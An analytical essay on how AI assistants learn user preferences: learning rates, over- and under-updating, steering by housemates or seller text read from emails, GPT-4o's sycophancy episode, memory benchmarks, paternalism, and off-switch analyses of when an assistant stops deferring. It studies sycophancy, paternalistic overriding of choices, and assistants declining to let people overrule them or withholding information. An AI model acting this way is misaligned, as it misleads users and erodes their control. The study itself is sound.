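In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that won and lost them varying amounts of money. In some blocks of 60 trials, the average amounts jumped every 9 to 15 trials, while in others they stayed constant. Separately, the amounts scattered around their average either a little (a standard deviation of 5 pence) or a lot (35 pence). The researchers chose these values to make a block with many jumps cover a similar range to a block with a lot of scatter, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the amounts.

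Participants correctly raised their learning rates when the averages jumped, but they did not consistently lower them when scatter increased. In blocks where the averages never moved, they raised their learning rates in response to scatter (p = 0.031). They were treating noise as drift in the blocks where that mistake does the most harm. An idealised statistical learner that saw the same sequences lowered its rate in response to noise, so the sequences contained enough information to do so.

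To find out what had gone wrong, Pulcu and Browning degraded the idealised learner. Removing its ability to register changes in noise made it react to noise far more strongly than people did. It matched people most closely when it could still track both noise and change, but only coarsely, so that at the extreme it could classify noise only as "high" or "low". The fitted version estimated noise more coarsely than change and mislabelled many noisy stretches as changeable. People learned faster where the degraded learner detected change and slower where it detected noise, so their behaviour made sense given its labels.

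The researchers fitted the degree of coarseness to each participant's choices, so it is not surprising that it accounted for those choices. They also checked it against a separate measure, participants' pupil size. The degraded learner's noise estimates explained some variation in pupil size that the intact learner's did not, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.04).

McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes*, varied noise and the frequency of changes independently in a simpler game, where people looked for a coin under one of two cups. They tested 80 people and then another 160. More frequent changes raised learning rates only when noise was low, which suggests that noise hid the changes. In the first experiment, people facing more noise switched cups more often after both losses and wins. They may have been choosing more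 randomly rather than mistaking bad luck for a change, because a higher learning rate would have made them more likely to stay after a win.

Other experiments found that people can tell drift from noise. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) reports two large experiments in which people, using only their observations, raised their learning rates with drift and lowered them with noise. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, found the same pattern in 2,532 people. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved around (drift), and wind blew the bags off course (noise). Across the whole sample, learning rates rose with the bird's movement and fell, even more clearly, with the wind.

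The averages hid large differences between people. Fang and Piray classed 526 participants as intact learners, who responded clearly and correctly to both sources. Another 349, about 14% of the sample, responded correctly to the bird but learned faster when the wind was stronger, which is over-updating. A further 315, about 12%, responded correctly to the wind but learned more slowly when the bird moved more, which is under-updating. These are the two reversals from Piray and Daw's simulations. More than half of participants met none of the three definitions.

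The researchers took the cut-offs from an earlier sample, so they did not choose them to produce these groups. Still, each person's learning rates are estimates from a limited number of trials, so some people will have been assigned to a group by chance. It is not known whether the same people would be in the same groups if they played again.

The results probably conflict partly because the researchers told participants different things. Fang and Piray explained in their cover story that the bird and the wind were separate. Pulcu and Browning told participants that the better option might change, but not that there were two kinds of uncertainty. People seem to be better at dividing surprises between two causes when they know there are two. If the same is true of assistants, a designer could gain something just by building in noise and drift as separate possibilities, even before working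 out how to estimate either one precisely.

The kind of change may matter too. When a hidden value moves in jumps, a large surprise is itself a sign of a jump, and more noise means more large surprises. Noise can then raise the learning rate by imitating jumps even while it makes each observation less informative. Reviewers of *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, a preprint that compares sudden with gradual change, think that these opposing effects could explain the disagreement. They can't be the whole explanation, because Fang and Piray also had 723 people play two games in which a hidden animal switched sides suddenly, and average learning rates still fell with noise. (In those games the rates came from a fitted model designed to represent both sources, so they are less direct evidence than the positions of the bucket.)

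Even people who know exactly how much drift and noise to expect don't adjust enough. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) showed 30 people repeated series of ten red or blue balls. The balls came from a mostly red urn that could be swapped for a mostly blue one at any point. Before each series, participants learned the chance of a swap per ball (1%, 5% or 10%) and how different the urns were (from 60:40 to 90:10). After each ball, they estimated the probability that the swap had happened.

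Their answers implied that they treated a 1% chance of a swap as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. They also misjudged the strength of the evidence. A blue ball should multiply the odds of a swap by 1.5 when the urns are similar and by 9 when they are very different, but people multiplied the odds by about 2 and about 3.5. They therefore overreacted when swaps were rare and the balls told them little, and underreacted when swaps were common and the balls told them a lot. They seem to have adjusted somewhat to the conditions but stayed too close to a middling response, much like the developer who sets K to 0.5 for everyone. This was not misattribution, because they had no need to work out which source was which.

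### Where the model stops fitting an assistant

The arithmetic from these games carries over only partly to an assistant, because a preference is rarely one number. A large bowl of tofu and a steak might both register as 50 grams of protein, but only ordering the steak suggests that a vegetarian has changed their mind. *HyperTrace* (2026) replaces the number with a set of weighted hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details". When the user picks one reply over another, hypotheses that predicted the choice gain weight. The system also occasionally adds hypotheses about other aspects of the user's preferences, so that it doesn't settle on one explanation too early. The trade-off between lag and jitter remains, since someone still has to decide how much one choice should shift the weights.

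Drift and noise also differ between preferences and between messages. In *PEARL*'s preference data, different aspects of what users want from a reply go out of date at different rates, so each person needs more than one learning rate. *HyperTrace* notes that greetings, typos and requests for clarification often carry no reliable evidence about preferences. For messages that carry none, s is very large in the filter, so the learning rate should be close to 0. Recognising those messages requires understanding language, which the equations don't help with.

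The filter also assumes that preferences change in many small steps. *SPRInG* (2026), a method for keeping a language model's personalisation up to date, makes the same assumption and treats telling gradual drift from passing noise as the central problem. But preferences can also change suddenly, as when someone gives up meat overnight. Piray and Daw expect their main conclusions to hold for sudden changes, and researchers often apply gradual models to such changes with reasonable success. A fixed learning rate still handles them badly, because it has to be low enough for the long periods when preferences barely change, which makes it too low when they change suddenly.

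The assumption about noise is probably the least realistic. The filter treats each lapse as independent of the last, but lapses can come in runs, as in the tiring week described earlier. Successive orders then resemble one another, which is supposed to indicate drift, so even a learner that estimates both sources would tend to raise its rate. The filter also assumes that lapses average zero. If they lean towards filling food, no learning rate above 0 will correct the estimate.

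An assistant built on a language model usually has no setting that corresponds to K. It has notes, a conversation history and habits from training. A memory that overwrites an old note whenever a new remark contradicts it behaves roughly as if K were 1, and a profile that nobody revises behaves as if K were 0. To measure an effective rate between these, a developer would have to give the assistant a surprising request and check how much its later choices change. To judge whether that rate was too high or too low for a particular person, the developer would also need to know how much that person's preferences drift and how noisy their choices are.

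## Treating noise as drift: following whims and being steered

Over-updating can start with a single line in the assistant's notes. One evening, a tired person tells the assistant to order steak. The assistant is right to place the order, but it makes the mistake of also writing "prefers steak" in its notes. The next morning it plans the week from those notes, so the grocery order has more meat and no lentils. The person finds out when the delivery arrives, and then has to work out why the menu changed, explain that the steak was a one-off, and get the old plan back.

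Designers know about this mistake and write rules against it. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a household robot whose planning model is allowed to store "always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "I don't want meat today". This matters because the same request for a sandwich led to a different plan once the stored diet had changed. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the variety of a model's replies, likewise doesn't count passing emotions or one-off requests as preferences. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT's memory also rules out short-lived facts.

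It is harder to say how often assistants make the mistake anyway. Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request, although the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed someone who said "from now on". They found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This suggests that ChatGPT did not invent most of the memories, but it doesn't rule out over-updating, since "wants steak" can accurately record what someone wanted on Tuesday without being true of them in general. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, 14 participants reviewed their own saved ChatGPT memories. They generally found them accurate, but several noticed memories that were out of date or came from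 one-off conversations they did not consider meaningful.

An assistant can also mistake a passing mood for a lasting one. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight people about what their AI companions remembered. One of them was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. With so few interviews, we can't tell how common this is.

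Deleting the saved note is not enough to undo the mistake. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that a fact stays in the chat it came from even after a user removes it from ChatGPT's saved memories and asks the model to forget it. Deleting the original message may not be enough either, because later replies in the same chat can depend on it. The paper is about private information, such as a user's location, but a stray preference could survive in the same way, for example in an earlier menu or shopping list.

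The person also has to notice. In the Kalman filter, an assistant with a high learning rate corrects itself as quickly as it went wrong, because the next lentil order pulls the estimate back. That assumes the person keeps placing orders of their own. Once the assistant orders steak by default, a person who is busy or doesn't like to complain sends no lentil order, and the assistant may count each steak they eat as further evidence. (They may even come to like steak because it keeps arriving, which is a different problem.)

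### Unstable service and abandoned plans

The most visible problem is that the service keeps changing, as it did at the learning rate of 0.9 in the protein example. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, considers this problem as an objection to personalising assistants at all. The objection is that people's preferences shift with mood and framing, so a system that adapts to them may amplify the noise and behave erratically.

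She replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as urgency, properly vary with context, so a system should adapt to each differently. This seems right, but it assumes that the system can tell the two kinds apart, and a system that could do that reliably would not be over-updating. Her reply is a better argument for trying to build such a system than for trusting existing ones.

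Unstable service is annoying, but the person can usually notice and tolerate it. Abandoned plans are worse because a plan depends on the assistant doing the same thing for a long time. Suppose the person eats cheap dinners to save for a trip, and the assistant moves the difference into savings every week. As in the earlier example, the person departs from the plan one evening in twenty. The chance of at least one departure in 30 evenings is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An assistant that dropped the plan at the first expensive dinner would therefore abandon about four in five such plans within a month, even though nobody had given up on the trip.

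One steak does little damage to the plan for the trip, but the trip may not happen if the assistant responds by stopping the weekly transfer. Most long-term plans allow for some bad evenings, and an assistant that treats a lapse as a change of mind removes that allowance.

### How many signals it takes to steer an assistant

An assistant that follows whims will also follow anyone who can imitate one. With a constant learning rate K, each signal leaves a share (1 − K) of the gap between the estimate and the signal. If the same signal arrives n times, the remaining gap is (1 − K)ⁿ of the original, so the estimate has moved by

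1 − (1 − K)ⁿ

of the distance. The number of identical signals needed depends heavily on K (the best rate in the protein example was 0.095):

| Learning rate K | Signals to move the estimate half the distance | Signals to move it 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.095 | 7 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The formula assumes that every signal is the same size, but the filter doesn't limit how far one signal can move the estimate. An order containing 135 grams of protein, perhaps because the person has two friends over, shifts the estimate by about 10 grams at K = 0.095, as much as seven steaks would. A low learning rate therefore protects better against many small signals than against one large one, unless the designer also caps the gap.

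Steady pressure is more dangerous than random noise of the same size. Suppose orders typically miss the true preference by 10 grams, sometimes over and sometimes under. At K = 0.095 the misses largely cancel out, and noise alone leaves the estimate about 2.2 grams off. Now suppose someone makes every order 10 grams too big. Each order still looks like an ordinary lapse, but the misses are all in the same direction, so the estimate ends up 10 grams too high.

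Lowering the learning rate helps much more against the noise than against the pressure. At K = 0.01, random misses leave the estimate only about 0.7 grams off. Steady pressure still eventually moves it by 10 grams. The lower rate only delays this, which can help by giving the person more time to notice and object.

Usually the signals are mixed. If the person keeps ordering 30 grams but someone else places one order in five, for 50 grams, the estimate settles at around 34 grams, a fifth of the way from 30 to 50. The learning rate affects only how fast the estimate gets there and how much it fluctuates.

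Repetition is also an unreliable sign of drift, because anyone who wants to steer an assistant can repeat the same signal. To tell this from a real change in preferences, the assistant needs other information, such as who sent the signals or why.

### Who sends the signals

Often the person shifts the assistant's estimate of their preferences without meaning to. A run of similar dinner orders during a bad week moves the estimate just as deliberate pressure would. Unlike deliberate pressure, though, a bad week ends, and if the person then goes back to ordering for themselves, their usual dinners bring the estimate back at the same speed.

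Someone else may be using the account, such as a partner ordering dinner from the shared tablet or a teenager talking to the kitchen speaker. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, points out that some of what the microphone picks up, such as "tell him I'll call back", is not addressed to the assistant. *CarryOn* keeps a separate file for each user and applies only the facts in the file of whoever is asking. That helps only if the robot knows who is asking. If a housemate orders under the person's name, the person's tastes will seem to have broadened.

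The signals may also come from text that the assistant reads while doing its job, such as emails, web pages and shared documents. An assistant that doesn't keep track of where its information came from could record a stranger's wish as the person's own. This is probably the most worrying source. A mood passes, and a housemate usually isn't trying to change what the assistant learns, but a seller has a reason to keep trying and can put the same text in front of many assistants at once. If the learning rate is high, reading the text once is enough to change the assistant's view of what the person wants. Checking the source of a signal is a much better defence here than lowering the rate, because strangers' messages aren't evidence of what this person wants, however many there are.

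### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-updating can also happen in training, when a developer treats people's immediate reactions as evidence of what they want from an assistant over time. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

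OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI says can favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

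That part of the episode fits this section's error quite well. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply when they read it. They may not want a year of replies like it, just as someone who enjoys a steak on a bad evening may not want one every night. A huge number of clicks doesn't solve the problem, because a bias towards agreement doesn't average out. It steers the model as steady pressure steers the filter, although nobody intended it to.

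OpenAI also lists "urging impulsive actions" and "reinforcing negative emotions" among the updated model's faults. These resemble over-updating in a single conversation, because the model reinforces a passing mood or encourages the person to act on it. For example, an assistant that responds to an angry message about work by helping the person plan their resignation has treated the anger as a settled wish to quit.

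Flattery is a different fault. A model can praise a bad business plan even when its notes correctly record that the person has repeatedly asked for blunt criticism. The praise is bad because it is false, whether or not the person's preferences have varied. Much of what made the update notorious was flattery, so the episode isn't a clean example of an assistant mistaking noise for drift.

The decision to release the update is a better example than much of the model's behaviour. Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It now says this was the wrong call. The company used evidence of short-term liking to change the default for a service with 500 million weekly users.

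OpenAI reports that user memory contributed to the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. These are sensible responses to the causes it described, but they are promises made in the week after the withdrawal, and long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than clicks because measuring it takes time. Two benchmarks from 2026 provide more direct evidence about newer models, although neither repeats the conditions of the GPT-4o update.

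### Short-term wants that outlive their occasion

In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants stop using a short-term preference once it has expired. The benchmark has 200 simulated users, built from over a million social-media interactions in a 30-day window. Each user's underlying history is resampled from the pooled histories of about ten similar people, so no simulated user is a copy of a real one. A language model then added chatbot conversations, messages and a calendar to each history.

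In this test, the assistant answers a question after a short-term intent has expired, and a judge records whether the answer relies on the outdated preference. Some systems read the whole history, some update a written summary as they go, and some search the files. One uses Mem0, a memory product that stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question.

GPT-5.5 with a written summary did best, scoring about 80%, but it still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 with Mem0 did worst, scoring 56.9% and relying on the outdated preference 51.4% of the time. The systems that searched the files scored around two-thirds and relied on the outdated preference 37% to 40% of the time. In typical failures, the system still focused on car shipping, cruise planning or resin art after the user had moved on.

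Comparing the two GPT-5.5 systems suggests that the form of the memory matters a lot. After a cruise is over, a fact about it is still close in meaning to a question about holidays, so a system that retrieves by similarity of meaning keeps finding it. A written summary gives the model repeated chances to remove the cruise or mark it as finished. Searching the full record didn't solve the problem, since finding evidence only helps if the model then checks whether it still applies.

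These scores measure over-updating imperfectly. An assistant that still talks about cruises may have recorded a temporary intent as a lasting interest, which is over-updating. Or it may have recorded the intent correctly but failed to notice that it had ended, which is closer to under-updating. The judge would mark both answers as outdated. Jiang and colleagues had also removed weakly supported preferences, so those in the test had much more support than a single steak order. The scores therefore don't show how the systems would treat one stray request.

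For the same reason, we should be careful with another of their results. They sorted 1,554 sustained patterns of interest by how each one developed. People kept returning to 77% of the interests, 13% faded, 8% were growing, and only about 1% were short bursts. Most whims would not have lasted long enough to be counted, so we can't conclude that only 1% of what people ask for is a whim.

A written memory can also make a model too ready to use what it contains. In three tests of whether assistants leave out personal information where it doesn't belong, GPT-5.5's score fell from about 75% with the full history to 71% with a written summary, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from under 60% to about 70%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats the summary as a clean profile in which everything is safe to reuse. If so, a stray note about steak could do more harm in a summary than in the full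 history, where the model would also see all the mentions of lentils.

### Memories that distort answers

In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how an assistant decides how much its memory should affect an answer. They wrote conversations of about ten turns in which a simulated user reveals a preference or belief, and followed each conversation with a question. They tested Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with seven memory systems each.

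The task closest to over-updating is about when a preference applies. In one example, a user who normally wants the cheapest way to travel is planning a trip with tired parents, one of whom has bad knees. The assistant should suggest something direct and accessible. If it suggests the cheapest option, it has applied a preference from the user's solo travel to every trip.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the whole conversation, it answered 79% of the scope questions correctly and wrongly followed the memory in 17%. With the memory system Mem0, it answered only 28% correctly but wrongly followed the memory in only 21%. About half of its answers were wrong in some other way, perhaps because Mem0 had lost details that the model needed. Over-following was clearly the main problem for the smaller Qwen3-8B with another memory system, SuperMemory. It wrongly followed the memory in 57% of cases,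 up from about 25% with the full conversation. Memory systems don't always make this error worse, since a third system, A-Mem, slightly improved DeepSeek's results on both measures.

Another task uses factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's memories. For example, a user who has fond associations with Sydney asks for the capital of Australia. Without memory, DeepSeek answered 74% of these questions correctly. With the seven memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 63%, and the share of answers that followed the user's memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. This is sycophancy more than over-updating, because the assistant isn't wrong about what the user prefers. It still matters for steering, because it shows that something stored in one conversation can change answers in another where the user never mentions it.

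(A third task tests whether assistants use an updated preference rather than the one it replaced. Failing it is under-updating. With the full conversation, DeepSeek used the outdated preference in 16% of cases, and with the memory systems in 22% to 49%.)

Failure to find the right memory explained only some of the errors. For three of the systems, with Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When DeepSeek had the full conversation, telling it to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where a remembered favourite conflicted with the evidence. But on questions where the assistant was supposed to use the memory, the instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points across the systems. Like a lower learning rate, a general instruction to be careful seems to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.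 Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average accuracy by about 10 to 28 points in all four set-ups tested.

Xiang and colleagues designed the questions to lead models into following the memory when they shouldn't. The error rates therefore apply to hard cases, and the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower. The simulated conversations are also short, so they don't include months of history to weigh against the memory.

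### Whether following the latest request is simply respect

Some people will find this concern about whims presumptuous. The person asked for steak, and an assistant that wonders whether they meant it seems to be putting its own idea of them above what they say. One user whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had asked for something iced on a hot day, and the companion replied with a reminder to avoid cold things. The user complained, "He does not respect my current choice."

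The complaint is fair, but it is about that day's drink. Nothing in it suggests that the user wanted the companion to assume they would want iced drinks from then on. An assistant can obey a request without inferring a lasting change from it. In an example from *Jarvis*, a user who usually spends forty dollars on snacks allows sixty "tonight". The assistant applies the higher limit to that night's order and keeps forty as the usual limit.

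The argument from respect supports obeying the request because the person made it, but it doesn't support a new standing menu in the same way, because the person never asked for one. If the assistant serves steak all month because of one order, it is putting its own prediction ahead of the person's earlier and much more considered instructions. An assistant that over-updates can therefore be less respectful than one that is slow to change. The argument is even weaker when someone else, such as a housemate, made the request, because following it does nothing to respect the person whose menu it changes.

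One argument for following the latest request is that people leave things unsaid because they expect an assistant to infer them. Guo and colleagues also heard from users who were disappointed when a companion failed to use what they had told it. A personal assistant would be much less useful if people had to say "from now on" every time their tastes changed. Assistants therefore have good reason to make inferences, but a single request for steak after months of lentils is still weak evidence that someone's tastes have changed.

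If the person does say "from now on", they have given an instruction about the future, and obeying it means changing the plan. They may still be speaking from a passing mood, but the assistant needs a reason to disregard the instruction, whereas without those words it would only need to avoid reading too much into what they said.

The distinction between obeying and inferring is least useful when one request has lasting effects. Suppose the tired person tells the assistant to cancel the weekly vegetable box, which has a six-month waiting list. Obeying could do lasting damage to the plan even if the assistant infers nothing about their preferences. If they were only tired, cancelling loses them the box for six months, but if they meant it, holding off disobeys a clear instruction about their own dinner.

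## Treating drift as noise: holding a person to goals they have left

Suppose the three steak dinners were the start of a lasting return to eating meat, but a month later the assistant is still ordering lentils. The cause may be staleness, meaning the assistant never registered the change. Perhaps the person bought the steaks at a restaurant, or mentioned that their doctor wanted them to get more iron, and the assistant didn't update its notes. Or the cause may be paternalism, meaning the assistant recorded every steak but treated each one as a mistake by someone who really wants lentils.

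A stale assistant and a paternalistic one both keep providing lentils, so the person may not be able to tell which problem they have until they complain. Telling the stale assistant "I eat meat now" gives it the information it was missing and should fix the menu, but a paternalistic assistant can treat the complaint as one more lapse.

### Whether an honest mistake can be paternalism

In *Paternalism*, Suber (1999) describes paternalism as acting for another person's good without their consent, as parents do for children, and adds that paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions. According to Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented to it, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote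 Y's good.

A stale assistant doesn't meet the last condition. It sends lentils because it mistakenly infers that the person asked for them, so it isn't overruling anyone. A waiter makes the same kind of mistake when he brings a regular customer the usual without knowing that they no longer like it.

The assistant that saw the steaks is a harder case. It set the person's choice aside because it judged that they had chosen badly and would be better off with lentils. This is the judgement Suber describes, even if the assistant measures "better off" by the person's own supposed preferences. Its designer could object that it has no opinion about what is good for the person and is only trying to work out what they want. But Dworkin's conditions don't require X's belief to be true, and many paternalists are sincere. So an honest error can be paternalism if it is an error about whether someone's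 choice should count.

The assistant also has to interfere. If it considers every steak a lapse but still delivers them all, and changes the menu when told to, it has a low opinion of the person's choices but hasn't acted on it. It becomes paternalistic when it puts tofu in the basket instead, or keeps the lentil order running after the person has cancelled it. (A program may not believe anything in the sense Dworkin had in mind. In that case, the relevant beliefs are those of the developers who decided how far it should discount surprising choices.)

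### How distrust feeds itself

The noisy-rational model shows how an assistant could come to discount someone's choices more and more. If β is the model's reliability parameter, the probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

where U(a) is how much the person values a, and the sum runs over every option b, including a. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a very high β describes someone who always identifies the best option, and a β of 0 describes someone who chooses at random.

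Suppose a person can order only lentils or steak for dinner, and values lentils one unit more. They then choose lentils with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). If they order steak one evening in twenty, β is about 2.9.

β also determines how much the assistant learns from an order. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that the person values lentils one unit more or that they value steak one unit more. A single steak then multiplies the odds that they prefer steak by exp(β), which is 19 for this person. For someone who chooses at random it is 1, so their orders carry no information.

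To estimate β, the assistant needs to know what the person was trying to choose. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses a calibration phase, in which researchers give people a goal and find the β that best explains their choices. This works because the researchers supplied the goal. An assistant planning someone's dinners might use its own estimate of their preference. If that estimate is out of date, every choice that follows the new preference looks like a mistake and lowers the estimate of β.

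Suppose the assistant estimates β from the last 20 dinners and assumes throughout that the person prefers lentils. The person then goes back to meat and orders steak every night, and each steak replaces an old lentil dinner in the sample.

| Steaks in the last 20 dinners | Estimated β | Factor by which the next steak raises the odds that they prefer steak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 19 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 |
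| 4 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 1 |

After the person orders steak nine times in a row, the assistant treats their orders as random and stops learning from them. It would treat the orders as informative again only if the person ordered lentils.

Whether this stops the assistant from ever changing its conclusion depends on how sure it was to begin with. If it started with even odds and saw 19 lentil dinners and one steak, the odds in favour of lentils are now about 10²³ to 1. With β fixed at 2.9, 18 more steaks would bring the odds back to even. With β falling as in the table, the first nine steaks shift the odds by a factor of only about 92,000 and later ones don't shift them at all, so the assistant would still conclude that the person prefers lentils after years of steak dinners.

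The assistant makes this mistake only because it judges new choices by the old preference. If it could also consider that the preference had changed, it would compare that explanation with random choice. Someone who now prefers steak, and is as reliable as before, would order it ten times in a row with a probability of about 60%. For someone choosing at random, the probability is about 0.1%. Ten steaks in a row are therefore about 600 times more likely if the preference has changed, which is enough to outweigh a fairly low prior probability of drift.

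An assistant that assumes preferences never change can also correct this mistake by estimating the preference and β together from the whole record. But it would not conclude that the person prefers steak until steak dinners outnumbered lentil dinners. After six months of mostly lentil dinners, that would take more than five months of steak.

A designer can't infer β from someone's choices, as the survey of reinforcement learning also points out, because doubling β has the same effect on the formula as doubling every value of U. Someone who orders steak and lentils about equally often may choose very unreliably, or may hardly care which they get. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result. If a system forces people to choose between options they can't compare, they may choose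 differently on different occasions, and the system will see them as irrational when they had no preference between the options.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) studied a similar problem in robotics. Twelve people pushed a robot arm while it carried a cup, to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated how rational each push would have looked to a robot whose model included only some of these features. A sensible push can look like noise to a robot that cannot represent what the person is correcting.

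In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot can represent only preferences about its distance from the table, and someone pushes it to keep a coffee mug upright. With β fixed, the robot learned a false preference about the table and moved back and forth. When it estimated β from the push, it got a low value, so it gave the push little weight and learned much less. This kept it from learning the wrong preference, but it still couldn't learn that the person cared about the mug's angle. An assistant that can't represent a changed preference has a similar problem, though its developers could fairly easily add the missing possibility.

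### Why a distrustful assistant stops deferring

Distrust also affects whether an assistant will let the person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always chooses correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, because the human will stop the robot only when the action would be bad.

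This can fail if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They show that the gain from letting the human decide, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's decisions hardly depend on the action's value, E[π′] is close to 0 and the robot has little to gain by deferring. The same is true if the robot is almost certain, because σ² is then close to 0. (In their paper a high β means an unreliable human, the reverse of the convention above.)

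In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows where to go and the toddler is unlikely to know when to stop it.

In a simpler version, suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the person wants this week's lentil order. Sending it is worth 1 if they do and −1 if they don't, and sending nothing is worth 0. Sending the order without checking has an expected value of 0.8. If the person can approve or cancel the order and decides correctly with probability r, the expected value is r − 0.1, so checking is worthwhile only if r is above 0.9. More generally, under these payoffs the assistant should defer only if it thinks the person is more likely to be right than it is.

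If the person had steak at one of the last 20 dinners, the assistant in the table would put r at 0.95 and let them decide. If they had it at three, the assistant would put r at 0.85 and send the lentils without checking. It would then miss the chance to hear that the person no longer wants lentils, the information most likely to correct its mistake. It is sensible to defer less to a toddler, but an adult who has changed their mind can look just as unreliable to an assistant that judges them by their old preference.

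Later work mostly supports the connection between uncertainty and deference, but changes the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the problem as a game in which the players have incomplete information about each other. In this game, a robot again has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too sure of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version represents an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility, which isn't how people make mistakes.

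*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates their preferences to a robot, which learns from them before deciding whether to defer. The paper proves that the robot always defers to a fully rational human. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot has to represent its own uncertainty about their preferences, or it may not defer. Representing that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, so an assistant can be unsure what someone wants and still decide that asking them wouldn't help.

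An assistant that distrusts someone might also restrict what they see. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant that shares people's goals can have a reason to withhold information from them if they follow the noisy-rational model and make more errors when they have complete information. For example, it might leave steakhouses off a list of restaurants to make the choice easier. In the theory this benefits the person because the assistant is acting optimally, but Emmons and colleagues warn that it could be harmful if the assistant is imperfectly aligned. An assistant working from an outdated preference is imperfectly aligned.

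The off-switch game involves a single decision, so it can't represent someone whose preferences change. Drift would give the assistant another reason to defer, because it keeps the assistant's uncertainty, σ², from ever falling to 0, as in the Kalman filter. An assistant that assumes fixed preferences has less and less reason to let the person overrule it as σ² shrinks.

### What models do when a life event changes a preference

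Language models don't usually estimate β explicitly, so we can't tell from these arguments which mistake the models make in practice. HorizonBench, the benchmark for which Li and colleagues surveyed human preferences, provides some evidence. The figures here come from the version of the paper dated November 2026.

The benchmark consists of 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. A user first expresses a preference. Later, a life event may change it, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. The model being tested must then choose which of five replies best suits the user now. If the preference has changed and the history contains the old one, one of the four wrong replies suits the old preference.

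In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia is getting over a breakup and responds well to stories and imagery. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps to follow. In the outdated reply, the assistant asks her to picture a lone advocate walking past shuttered storefronts at dawn.

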